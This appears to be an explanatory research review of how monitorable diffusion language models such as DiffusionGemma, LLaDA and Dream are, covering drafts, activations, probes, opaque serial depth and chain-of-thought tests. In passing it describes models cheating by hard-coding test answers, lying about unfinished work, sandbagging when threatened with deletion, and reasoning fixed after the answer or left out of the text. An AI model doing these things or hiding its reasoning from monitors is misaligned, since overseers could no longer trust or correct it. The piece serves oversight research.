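# Monitorability of diffusion language models: what their internal representations reveal about their behaviour

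## How does a diffusion language model write, and what can be inspected while it does?

A diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by starting with a block of noise and refining the whole block over repeated passes. Most language models today are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from left to right, and cannot go back to change an earlier one. Diffusion comes from image generation, where a network turns random noise into a picture by removing some of the noise at each pass. Text needs its own kind of noise because a token can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* notes that tokens are discrete while pixel values are continuous.

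An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text x of L tokens into one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Each factor takes one pass through the network. Developers train a diffusion language model, which has no such chain of factors, by damaging clean text with a known random procedure and adjusting the network until it predicts the original tokens well. To write new text, the model starts from fully damaged text and repairs it gradually. A denoising step is one pass through the network plus the token update that follows.

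Diffusion language models are attractive because they are fast. When a graphics processor generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and loading them to process 256 tokens takes little longer than loading them to process one. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100 processor, compared with 204 for the autoregressive model it came from. The advantage shrinks as more users share the processor, and from around 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model produces more text in total.

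The method that makes the model fast also makes it harder to oversee. An autoregressive model's text is a full record of the tokens it chose, in the order it chose them. DiffusionGemma returns the last of about a dozen drafts, and ordinary users never receive the earlier ones.

### Masks and random tokens

Developers damage text in two main ways. The simpler one replaces tokens with a special mask symbol. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model built this way at Renmin University of China and Ant Group. For each training text, the researchers drew a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masked each token independently with probability t, and scored the network only on its guesses for the masked positions.

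LLaDA writes by reversing the masking process, starting from a fully masked response. At each step it predicts every masked token at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. When the masking rate goes from t to a lower rate s, it re-masks a fraction s/t of those predictions. With a 100-token response and ten equal steps, the first step predicts all 100 tokens and keeps about ten, the second predicts the other 90 and keeps about ten more, and so on. In theory, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep. Nie and colleagues also tried keeping the model's most confident predictions, and dividing the response into blocks that the model fills from left to right. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, also uses masks.

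The second kind of damage, which DiffusionGemma uses, replaces tokens with others drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Unlike masks, these random tokens look like any other token, so the network has to work out which parts of the text are noise, and its training score covers every position. A model that works with random tokens can revise any position until the block is finished. In a masked model, according to Google's explainer, a word that has replaced a mask stays even if the surrounding text later makes it wrong.

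The two kinds of half-finished draft also look different. A LLaDA draft has blanks where words are still missing, and the words already filled in will stay. A DiffusionGemma draft has arbitrary words mixed in with the settled ones, and any of them may change at the next step.

### DiffusionGemma step by step

Google DeepMind announced DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 as an experimental release with open weights, so anyone can download the model and inspect its internals (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). The most detailed accounts of how it runs are the technical report and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, an interpretability study by Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), also from Google DeepMind.

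The network first reads the prompt once, using causal attention, which lets the computation at each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. It stores the results in a cache that all later passes can use. Then the sampler, the program that turns the network's predictions into tokens, fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.

Each denoising step begins with a pass over the whole canvas. At every position, the network takes the embedding of the current token (the vector that represents it) and adds a second vector that carries over its prediction from the previous step. This second vector is zero at the first step. In this pass, attention runs in both directions, so position 5 can draw on position 200 and vice versa. Every position can also attend to the cached prompt. The pass outputs logits, which are scores for every token in the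 vocabulary at each of the 256 positions.

The sampler divides the logits by a temperature, which falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the run and so makes the predictions sharper. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. From these the model forms the matrix that it hands to the next step, the self-conditioning state S:

S = softmax(logits / temperature) · W_E

Here W_E is the table of token embeddings. At each position, the formula averages all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "dark" 0.3, the vector at that position is 0.7 times the embedding of "red" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dark". A small feedforward network transforms S before it enters the next pass. A blend like this generally doesn't match any single word, and whether an overseer can turn it back into words has to be tested.

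Next the sampler draws a candidate token for each of the 256 positions independently, so the tokens may not fit together. If a sentence could mention either New York or Los Angeles, for example, the draws may produce "New Angeles". To reduce such errors, DiffusionGemma uses entropy to select candidates that are unlikely to clash and keeps only those. A position's entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

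The keeping rule sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts the longest run from the start of that list for which the sum of the entropies, minus the largest of them, is at most 0.1. Take four positions with entropies 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.9:

| Positions accepted | Sum of entropies | Largest entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
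| 3 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The first three positions together stay under the bound, but adding the fourth exceeds it. The sampler therefore keeps the first three candidates and replaces the token at the fourth position with a new random one.

The largest entropy is subtracted from the sum because the resulting difference bounds how much the accepted tokens can depend on one another, and a single uncertain token can depend on near-certain ones hardly at all. Every step therefore accepts at least one token, and the last token accepted can be an uncertain one. If the third entropy had been 0.04 instead of 0.08, the difference for all four tokens would have been 0.09, and the step would have accepted the very uncertain fourth token too.

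Engels and colleagues stress that the sampler applies the acceptance rule from scratch at each step, so a token that it kept at step 4 can turn back into noise at step 5. The self-conditioning state covers all 256 positions, including those that the sampler has just overwritten. A position may show a random token on the canvas while its self-conditioning vector still encodes a fairly definite guess, which someone reading only the canvas would miss.

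The loop ends after 48 steps, or earlier if the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as one step before. The model then returns the most probable token at each position. In the technical report's tests, the loop took about 12 steps on average. With written reasoning switched on, it averaged 9.4 steps on easy code from the programming test HumanEval and 17.1 on hard competition problems from Codeforces.

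A short run is a sign of confidence but doesn't guarantee a good answer. Earlier in training, the model often repeated the same tokens under this sampler, its entropy collapsed, and the loop stopped early on a bad answer.

In one example from the report, two models had to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before showing their reasoning. The autoregressive Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the sum, and then had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma's finished text began with the right answer, −25, but its early drafts had favoured −1 and then −15. It settled on −25 only as the reasoning further down the canvas took shape. The process took five steps, and neither wrong answer appears in the finished text.

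Once a canvas is done, the network reads it with causal attention, adds it to the cache after the prompt, and starts on a new random canvas. It can't go back and change the old one. Long outputs are therefore autoregressive between canvases, and later words can shape earlier ones only within the same 256-token canvas. Across seven benchmarks with written reasoning, the average output was about 4,000 tokens, or some sixteen canvases. On the mathematics competition AIME 2026, it was about 6,400 tokens, or some twenty-five canvases. An overseer who reads a long chain of thought from DiffusionGemma sees the canvases in the order the model wrote them.

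### How the three models came about

DiffusionGemma's developers built it from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary language model that couldn't denoise text at all. That model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token. The developers retrained it in two stages, on less than a tenth as many tokens as its original training used.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers replaced a random share of the tokens in each 256-token block with noise and trained the network to recover the originals, given the clean text before the block. The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which raised the quality of the answers, with distillation, which trained the model to reach in a few steps what had previously taken many. The model went from generating 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20, and its outputs shrank to roughly half their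 former length. As a result, an overseer has fewer drafts to read and fewer words of reasoning in the last one.

The model lost some ability in the conversion. DiffusionGemma scores 69.1 on AIME 2026, against 88.3 for Gemma 4. The same weights can still write one token at a time, and score 84.2 in that mode. So they retain much of the original model's ability, but benchmark scores can't show how closely the internal representations still match.

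Dream was also adapted from an autoregressive model. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started with the weights of Qwen2.5 7B and trained on 580 billion more tokens, then on 1.8 million pairs of instructions and responses. To disturb the inherited weights as little as possible, they kept the autoregressive offset, in which the vector at position i is used to predict the token at position i + 1. Most diffusion language models instead predict each masked token at its own position.

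Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch, rather than starting from an autoregressive model. They trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Its attention runs in both directions over the prompt and the response. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces a successor, iLLaDA, which also has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch.

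These histories affect how far a finding about one model applies to others. Dream shares an autoregressive origin with DiffusionGemma and a type of noise with LLaDA, but matches neither model on both. A result that holds only in DiffusionGemma could come from its starting weights, random-token noise, self-conditioning or second training stage.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor is a person, a model or a simple classifier that reads some of what a model produces and predicts a property of its behaviour from it. DiffusionGemma offers four kinds of material:

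| Material | Content | Amount for one full canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | The answer and any written reasoning | 256 tokens |
| Intermediate canvases | The tokens after each denoising step, part settled and part random | 256 tokens per step, so about 3,000 over twelve steps |
| Self-conditioning state | Averages of token embeddings, weighted by predicted probability | 256 vectors per step |
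| Activations | The vectors that the network computes inside a pass | 256 vectors per layer and step |

The activations of most interest here are those of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result. An autoregressive model computes one residual-stream vector per layer for each token it writes. A diffusion language model recomputes the vectors for all positions at every denoising step, so a canvas that takes twelve steps yields twelve times as many. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations at a given layer as a three-dimensional array, indexed by vector component, position in the text and denoising step. A monitor's designer has to choose where in that array to look. *D²-Monitor* averages over the positions, on the grounds that bidirectional attention spreads relevant information across the text, and so gets one vector per step. In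 DiffusionGemma, a monitor could also read the activations from the causal pass that adds a finished canvas to the cache, which computes one vector per token and layer, as an autoregressive model would.

The third row of the table does not apply to LLaDA. Each step receives only the prompt and the partly masked response, so everything the model carries from one step to the next is in tokens.

What a researcher can inspect depends on access. With open weights, an outside researcher can record all four kinds of material. Outsiders can use a closed model such as Inception Labs' Mercury 2 only through the company's interface, which gives them the finished text. Expense can limit even a developer with full access. Engels and colleagues warn that feeding a monitor the predictions from every denoising step would make its input much longer and more expensive.

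A person can read text and canvases directly, but needs tools to interpret activations. The most common tool is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to produce a single score, w · h + b. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, so that the score is high for one class and low for the other. Running a probe takes very little computation compared with a pass of the model, so it is practical to run one continuously. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it.

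AUC is a common measure of how well such a classifier separates the two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a probe for harmful requests has an AUC of 0.9, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in 90% of such pairs. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a probe with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms at whatever threshold is chosen.

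Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects what the model writes. The researcher adds a vector, such as the weights of a probe, to the activations at some layer while the model is writing, and checks whether the text changes in the expected way. Almost any large vector will disturb the output, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same size. In a diffusion language model, the researcher must also choose the positions and denoising steps at which to add the vector, since later steps can revise changes made in earlier ones.

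## What would it mean for such a model to be monitorable?

Whether DiffusionGemma is monitorable depends on who is monitoring it, what they can read and what they want to predict, so anyone who calls a model monitorable has to specify all three. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) adopts the same definition.

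The property being monitored may be an influence on the answer, such as whether a hint in the prompt swayed it, a step in the process, such as whether the model applied a certain theorem, or a feature of the outcome, such as whether code cheats its tests. Good results on one kind don't carry over to another. In the earlier work that Bürger and colleagues review, monitors that read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before or alongside its answer) reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks, but models that followed a hint rarely mentioned it there.

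Monitorability depends just as much on what the monitor can see. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates monitors that see only the prompt from those that see the output or the chain of thought, and compares the accuracy of the best possible monitor with and without the reasoning. The comparison is needed because a monitor can infer a lot from the prompt alone. If a user asks for malware, a monitor can guess what the code will do without reading any reasoning.

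Monitors of DiffusionGemma can also differ in how many of the model's drafts they see. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms, and swapped in "Gold" once those had settled. A monitor that follows the model's predictions from step to step can see the 3 that a monitor with only the finished text would miss.

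Influence is the hardest kind of property to score, because nobody can tell from a single answer whether a hint caused it. Researchers compare rates instead. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. If p₁ is larger, then at least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers owe something to the hint. Let a be the share of those answers whose chain of thought admits the influence. The score is a / R, capped at 1. Suppose a hint raises the rate from 20% to 50%, and the model admits its influence in 15% of the hinted answers. Then R is 0.6 and the score is 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. A monitor that always blamed the hint would get a perfect score, so Guan and colleagues also count false alarms.

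### Faithfulness, interpretability and safety

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Suppose a model's activations already determine that it will cheat before it writes that the tests are broken and that it will therefore hard-code the expected values. The stated reason may not be why the model cheats, but anyone who reads it can still predict the cheating.

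Interpretability means understanding how a network computes its outputs, which monitoring doesn't require. A linear probe can detect harmful requests with an AUC of 0.95 even if its designers don't know how the network computes the feature the probe reads. Anyone who can run the probe can then monitor the model for harmful requests.

A model's safety depends on what it does, whether or not anyone can predict it. One of Guan and colleagues' tests removes the image from a chart-reading task and checks whether the model lies about having completed it. DiffusionGemma behaved well and never lied, so Engels and colleagues had no lies on which to test a monitor and learned nothing about the model's monitorability from this test. A model that openly announced its sabotage would be unsafe but monitorable.

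### Readable drafts, unclear procedure

Engels and colleagues divide transparency into two parts. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its intermediate state. It has algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its output.

A reader of an autoregressive model's written reasoning can usually follow the argument as well as the words, because the reasoning imitates human reasoning and later words can't have shaped earlier ones. With text diffusion, a reader can understand the words without being able to follow the argument. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical model whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose second reads "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model's best guess has changed but can't tell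 why from either draft.

DiffusionGemma did something similar when Engels and colleagues asked it to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 3, its predictions were split about evenly between one-digit and two-digit answers, and 12 was the most likely two-digit answer. At step 4, its most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in its reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8.

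All of these drafts are legible, but they don't show whether the model guessed 9 or got it by including 400 (20²), which would make 9 the correct count. The written square roots probably caused the correction, since they appeared just before it, but the order alone doesn't prove it.

How much the history of drafts matters depends on the property being monitored. A monitor can predict the final answer from the latest draft alone, but to determine whether the model worked the answer out, or copied it from a hint and justified it afterwards, it needs some information about the procedure the model used.

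### Opaque serial depth

One argument for trusting a chain of thought is that an autoregressive model can do only a limited amount of serial computation between one token and the next, so long step-by-step reasoning has to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable state.

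To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Operations that can run side by side count once, so only sequence adds depth. Adding four numbers takes two rounds (two pairs, then the two sums), and adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
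- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. Formally, the depth of a function f is

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the longest path in C),

where the size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table could stand in for any computation at very little depth. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound.

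The researcher then marks which states are interpretable and restarts the depth count at each one. In an autoregressive model, every written token is an interpretable state, so the opaque depth is the depth of a single pass, however many tokens the model writes. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model, the bound on this depth is 4,490 at the maximum text length, and doubling that length adds only 8. If a model feeds its own unreadable vectors back in, the passes form one long chain.

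For DiffusionGemma, the bound depends on whether the self-conditioning state counts as interpretable. Engels and colleagues computed it both ways, at a text length of 256,000 tokens. The rows below for 12 and 16 steps are added here and are calculated from the two published DiffusionGemma figures, assuming that every step adds the same depth (12,435 per step on top of a fixed 11,136).

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
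|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state unreadable, 12 steps | about 160,000 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, state unreadable, 16 steps | about 210,000 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, state unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The figure of 28.6 is a worst case, calculated for a sampler that runs all 48 steps. Engels and colleagues put the usual number at 12 to 16. Depth doesn't build up from one canvas to the next, because only finished text passes between them and the calculation treats finished text as interpretable.

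The multiples are also rough, since each is one upper bound divided by another. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. This involves sorting, which the software that computes the bounds counts as real depth, even though the sorting only speeds up the calculation and the software reverses it afterwards. That is why Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without such experts, gets a bound of only 13,750. But the gap between 1.1 and roughly 8 to 29 is too wide to be an artefact of this kind.

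### What should count as interpretable?

The choice between 1.1 and 28.6 therefore depends on whether the self-conditioning state counts as interpretable, and the research groups disagree about how to decide that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two approaches. The first is to test how well people can answer questions about the model's computation from the state alone. The second is to examine how the model was trained. If training pushed a state to imitate human text, its tokens should keep roughly their human meanings. For this reason, they count the intermediate drafts of typical text diffusion models as interpretable, provided that training covers one denoising step at a time. The argument is weaker when training also rewards correct answers, as DiffusionGemma's second training stage did, because those rewards favour any intermediate content that helps, whether or not people can read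 it.

Engels and colleagues examine the state empirically and find it largely readable, which gives them the 1.1. At Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a version based only on architecture and training, described in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. In this version, a state breaks the chain only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable content there, and nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs or changed the kind of data they represent. LLaDA and Dream meet this standard because they pass on only tokens and masks, but DiffusionGemma does not, since it also passes on continuous vectors that pretraining never tied to human-readable content.

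The same disagreement arises over chains of thought built from blended token embeddings, which closely resemble the self-conditioning state. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call these interpretable, partly because the models had no special training to use them. That reason doesn't apply to DiffusionGemma, which was trained to use its self-conditioning state.

Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading a model's internals can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect the tools to work less well as models grow. Their standard is also practical, because a developer can apply it before there is a trained model to test. Its weakness is that evidence about how readable a model actually is can't change the result. DiffusionGemma would get the same high figure even if researchers could read every vector perfectly, and a model would keep its low figure even if ordinary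 training had turned its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues themselves suspect that even token-only diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because so much text changes at once.

The stricter standard seems better for a developer choosing what to build, but an overseer who already has DiffusionGemma's weights has little reason to ignore direct tests of what the state contains.

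### Room for hidden reasoning

Depth measures how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be, not whether training has produced one, so even a depth of 608,016 wouldn't show that DiffusionGemma reasons in secret. The software calculates depth from the architecture alone, so a network with random weights, which can't reason, gets the same figure as the trained model. *Does DiffusionGemma Do Latent Reasoning?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports no evidence of opaque reasoning in the state between steps.

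A low figure is only partly reassuring. It limits long hidden computations, but an influence that needs little computation can still fit in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model may need a chain of thought to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in one pass without mentioning it.

Bürger and colleagues then tested autoregressive models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families on problems that the models had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without writing out their reasoning. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable only when the property being monitored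 itself takes many consecutive passes to work out. If they are right, a chain of thought is a better safeguard against elaborate plans than against quick biases, even in a model with low depth.

### What evidence from the activations can establish

Activations might reveal what the text leaves out, but experiments on them support claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode a property from the model's activations. If the probe works on new examples, an overseer can expect it to flag the property on similar inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cautions researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. For instance, the probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the property.

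A probe trained on an autoregressive model may also work, without refitting, on a diffusion model converted from it. *Does DiffusionGemma Do Latent Reasoning?* reports that a clickbait probe trained on Gemma 4 gave almost the same scores on two test texts when it was applied to DiffusionGemma's activations instead. If this held across many examples, an overseer could conclude that the conversion had left the probe's direction largely in place, and could reuse the probe without collecting new labels, though the alarm threshold would still need checking. A failed transfer would be less informative, because the information might have moved to a different direction where a new probe could find it. LLaDA was not converted from an autoregressive model, so its developers have no earlier probe to reuse.

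Neither result shows that the model uses the information. Steering comes closer, but it shows only that a direction can affect the text. If the behaviour disappears when the information is removed, that is better evidence that the model normally relies on the information.

A probe can predict behaviour from a representation that merely correlates with it, even if the model doesn't use that representation to produce the behaviour. But the correlation can break when the inputs change, or when further training rewards the model for avoiding detection. If the model relies on the representation that the probe reads, it can't easily lose the signal without also changing the behaviour.

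Which property a probe decodes matters as much as the strength of the claim. Clickbait is a feature of the text the model reads, so a person could label it without running the model, and a monitor given only the prompt might do as well as the probe. Decoding clickbait shows that the model represents the topic, but does not help predict what the model will do.

Given the same prompt, a model may write honest code in one run and hard-code the test answers in the next. A probe for cheating has to tell those runs apart, preferably before the cheating is visible in the text. If researchers trained the probe on prompts about cheating and prompts about something else, it might learn only the topic, and would then flag a model's explanation of why cheating is wrong.

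Diffusion complicates labelling because DiffusionGemma can draft a hard-coded answer at step 4 and replace it with a genuine solution by step 8. Whoever labels the training examples has to decide whether an abandoned draft counts as cheating.

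## Does the finished text show how the answer was reached?

Engels and colleagues gave DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 the same monitorability tests and found that a monitor could predict the two models' behaviour about equally well from the text the models wrote. The tests are the public part of Guan and colleagues' collection and follow three designs.

In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, measure how far the model's answers shift, and check whether a monitor can find the influence in the text. Four of the nine intervention tests add a hint to a multiple-choice question. One of the four puts the hint in cipher to test whether the model reasons in code. Two other tests add the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute.

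A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as by applying a specific theorem. The monitor has to find one of those ways in the reasoning.

An outcome-property test sets up a situation where the result reveals the behaviour. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the unit tests, the model must have tampered with the tests, and the monitor has to find signs of the tampering.

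### How the scoring works

Guan and colleagues score monitors with a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its simplest form:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it passes a case that doesn't. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 coding runs, and the monitor flags 32 of those and passes 45 of the 60 honest ones. The rates are 0.8 and 0.75, so the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

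Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues describe the version for intervention tests in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). This version adjusts the true positive rate for hinted answers the model would have given anyway, and combines the result with true negative rates from runs with and without the hint. For process tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports only the true positive rate.

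### Similar scores, but on half the datasets

Only six of the twelve public datasets allowed a comparison between the two models:

| Design | Public datasets | Datasets compared | Content of those compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 9 | 4 | Three with hints on science or maths questions, one with a user's opinion on a dispute |
| Process | 2 | 2 | Theorems needed for maths and physics problems |
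| Outcome property | 1 | 0 | None |

Five intervention datasets were excluded because at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. The outcome dataset was excluded because DiffusionGemma never lied about the missing chart.

The missing datasets include the ones closest to the usual safety concerns. One tests whether a model deliberately answers badly when someone threatens to delete it for showing dangerous knowledge. Another tests whether demographic details in a user's stored memories bias the model's advice. The similar scores are therefore evidence about hints, one kind of flattery and the use of theorems, but they provide very little evidence about deception.

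DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains were easier to monitor, so Engels and colleagues expect that the shorter chains lowered DiffusionGemma's scores, if they had any effect.

Later evidence suggests the effect may be small. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three autoregressive models to reason in fewer tokens, and the models still acknowledged influences on their answers about as often as before unless the compression was very heavy. This is perhaps because it takes only a sentence to say that a user's suggestion mattered. When monitorability fell, the size of the drop tracked how much the chains of thought had been shortened rather than their final length.

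A more serious limit is that the models' responses ran over many canvases. DiffusionGemma writes these in order, so a monitor reading a long response gets something close to an ordinary chain of thought, in pieces of 256 tokens. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result and that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower. They call for new tests in which the model does all its reasoning in fewer than 256 tokens, but as of early October 2026 nobody seems to have published one. Such tests will matter more if later models use larger canvases, since complex reasoning could then fit into a single canvas.

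### What a reader of one canvas can miss

Within a canvas, a diffusion language model can work out parts of its answer in a different order from the one in which they appear in the text. Engels and colleagues followed DiffusionGemma's predictions from step to step in a series of case studies, which show that this happens but not how often.

The simplest example is the length of a response. The researchers asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model gave a probability close to 1 to padding, the filler that follows the end of a response, at every position beyond about the 55th, but its predictions for most of the words were still uncertain. The finished response had 50 tokens.

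The padding predictions also give an estimate of the length. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that position i holds padding, then

expected length = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₂₅₆).

If padding has probability 0 at the first 40 positions, 0.5 at the next 20 and 1 after that, the expected length is 40 + 10 = 50. In tests that varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate tracked the final length closely after one step and almost perfectly after three. An autoregressive model may also encode roughly how long its answer will be, but its early tokens don't fix the length.

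The order of writing matters more in the question about square numbers between 400 and 800, where the model changed its answer from 9 to 8 after its reasoning had filled in. The prompt asked for the answer first, so the finished text opens with 8 and then gives the working. Someone who assumed that the model wrote from left to right would wrongly conclude that it had guessed 8 and then justified the guess. The model doesn't always correct itself like this. Sometimes it locks in an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning has converged, often because a different answer would take up a different number of tokens and shift everything after it.

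Code can mislead in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function, it first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code block, then the main loop, and only then the tracking variables and comments that stand above the loop. They saw this skeleton-first pattern in many coding prompts. The comments describe a loop the model had already written, though their position makes them look like a plan. A monitor that searched them for stated intentions would find only these descriptions.

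### Smearing

Some intermediate drafts aren't coherent texts. In token smearing, the model predicts with confidence that a word will appear but not where, so it spreads the word's probability over neighbouring positions. When asked for a function that checks whether brackets balance, DiffusionGemma predicted the word "bracket" across a large part of the function's description before the word settled in its final places. Newlines spread even further. Smearing disappears when each token depends on the one before. The researchers saw none in a Collatz sequence, where each number is calculated from the last and the model can't guess more than one number ahead.

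In sequence smearing, the model holds two whole candidate sequences at once. This happened early in the square-numbers example, while a one-digit and a two-digit answer were both still candidates. A two-digit answer takes one more token, so the model had to hold two versions of the rest of the sentence, one shifted a position to the right, until only the one-digit answer remained.

Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning because a monitor can see the alternatives at each position but may struggle to work out which of them belong together. In their examples, the model used smearing only to settle the spacing, and they found no convincing case of the model holding two sequences with quite different meanings.

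Researchers writing on the Alignment Forum in 2026 found a case in which DiffusionGemma switched answers partway through. They asked it for a palindrome made of whole words. For the first few steps the draft was a sentence about falling leaves, while the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose. Then the second sentence replaced the first. The finished text doesn't show that there was another candidate, though in this case it hardly matters.

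The "Gold" example goes further, because the token missing from the finished text was part of the calculation. If the sequence runs 5, 8, 13, 21, the instruction turns 13 into "1Gold", but the model still needs the 13 to get from 8 to 21. Engels and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, can't do this task without a chain of thought. DiffusionGemma doesn't always manage it either. Sometimes "Gold" never rises above second or third place in its predictions, possibly because the 3 it predicted early on is hard to replace.

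This is the clearest evidence that the finished text can lack a step the answer depended on. The case is mild, because anyone who has read the prompt can turn "Gold" back into a 3. Monitoring would be difficult if the replacement followed a rule that existed only inside the model, but nobody has reported DiffusionGemma doing that.

### Answers that settle before their reasons

The most worrying mismatch for oversight occurs when a model decides on its answer before writing reasoning to fit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning and reviews evidence that autoregressive models do it too. For instance, they sometimes give the same answer when researchers replace their chain of thought with an incorrect one.

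Diffusion makes it easier to generate reasoning for an answer that is already fixed. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes giving a masked model a question and its answer and having it fill in the reasoning between them. The resulting reasoning is of high quality, which makes it useful as training data. But this also means that convincing reasoning from such a model is not evidence that the reasoning came before the answer.

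Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, measured how often masked models fix the answer first without intervention, by recording the step at which each token became permanent. On competition maths problems with a 512-token canvas, LLaDA's answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through the run, compared with 50% for the median reasoning token. In 74% of responses, the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning printed above it.

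How much of the reasoning is written after the answer depends heavily on the model and the canvas length. LLaDA wrote about 80% of its reasoning after the answer on the shorter canvases, but only 2% on a canvas of 1,024 tokens. For Dream, whose initial weights came from an autoregressive model, the share was 2% or less at every length. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) reports similarly early answers from diffusion models that take images as well as text. In one setting, these models gave their final answer before the seventh step in over 30% of cases, though they did so less often with more steps and longer outputs.

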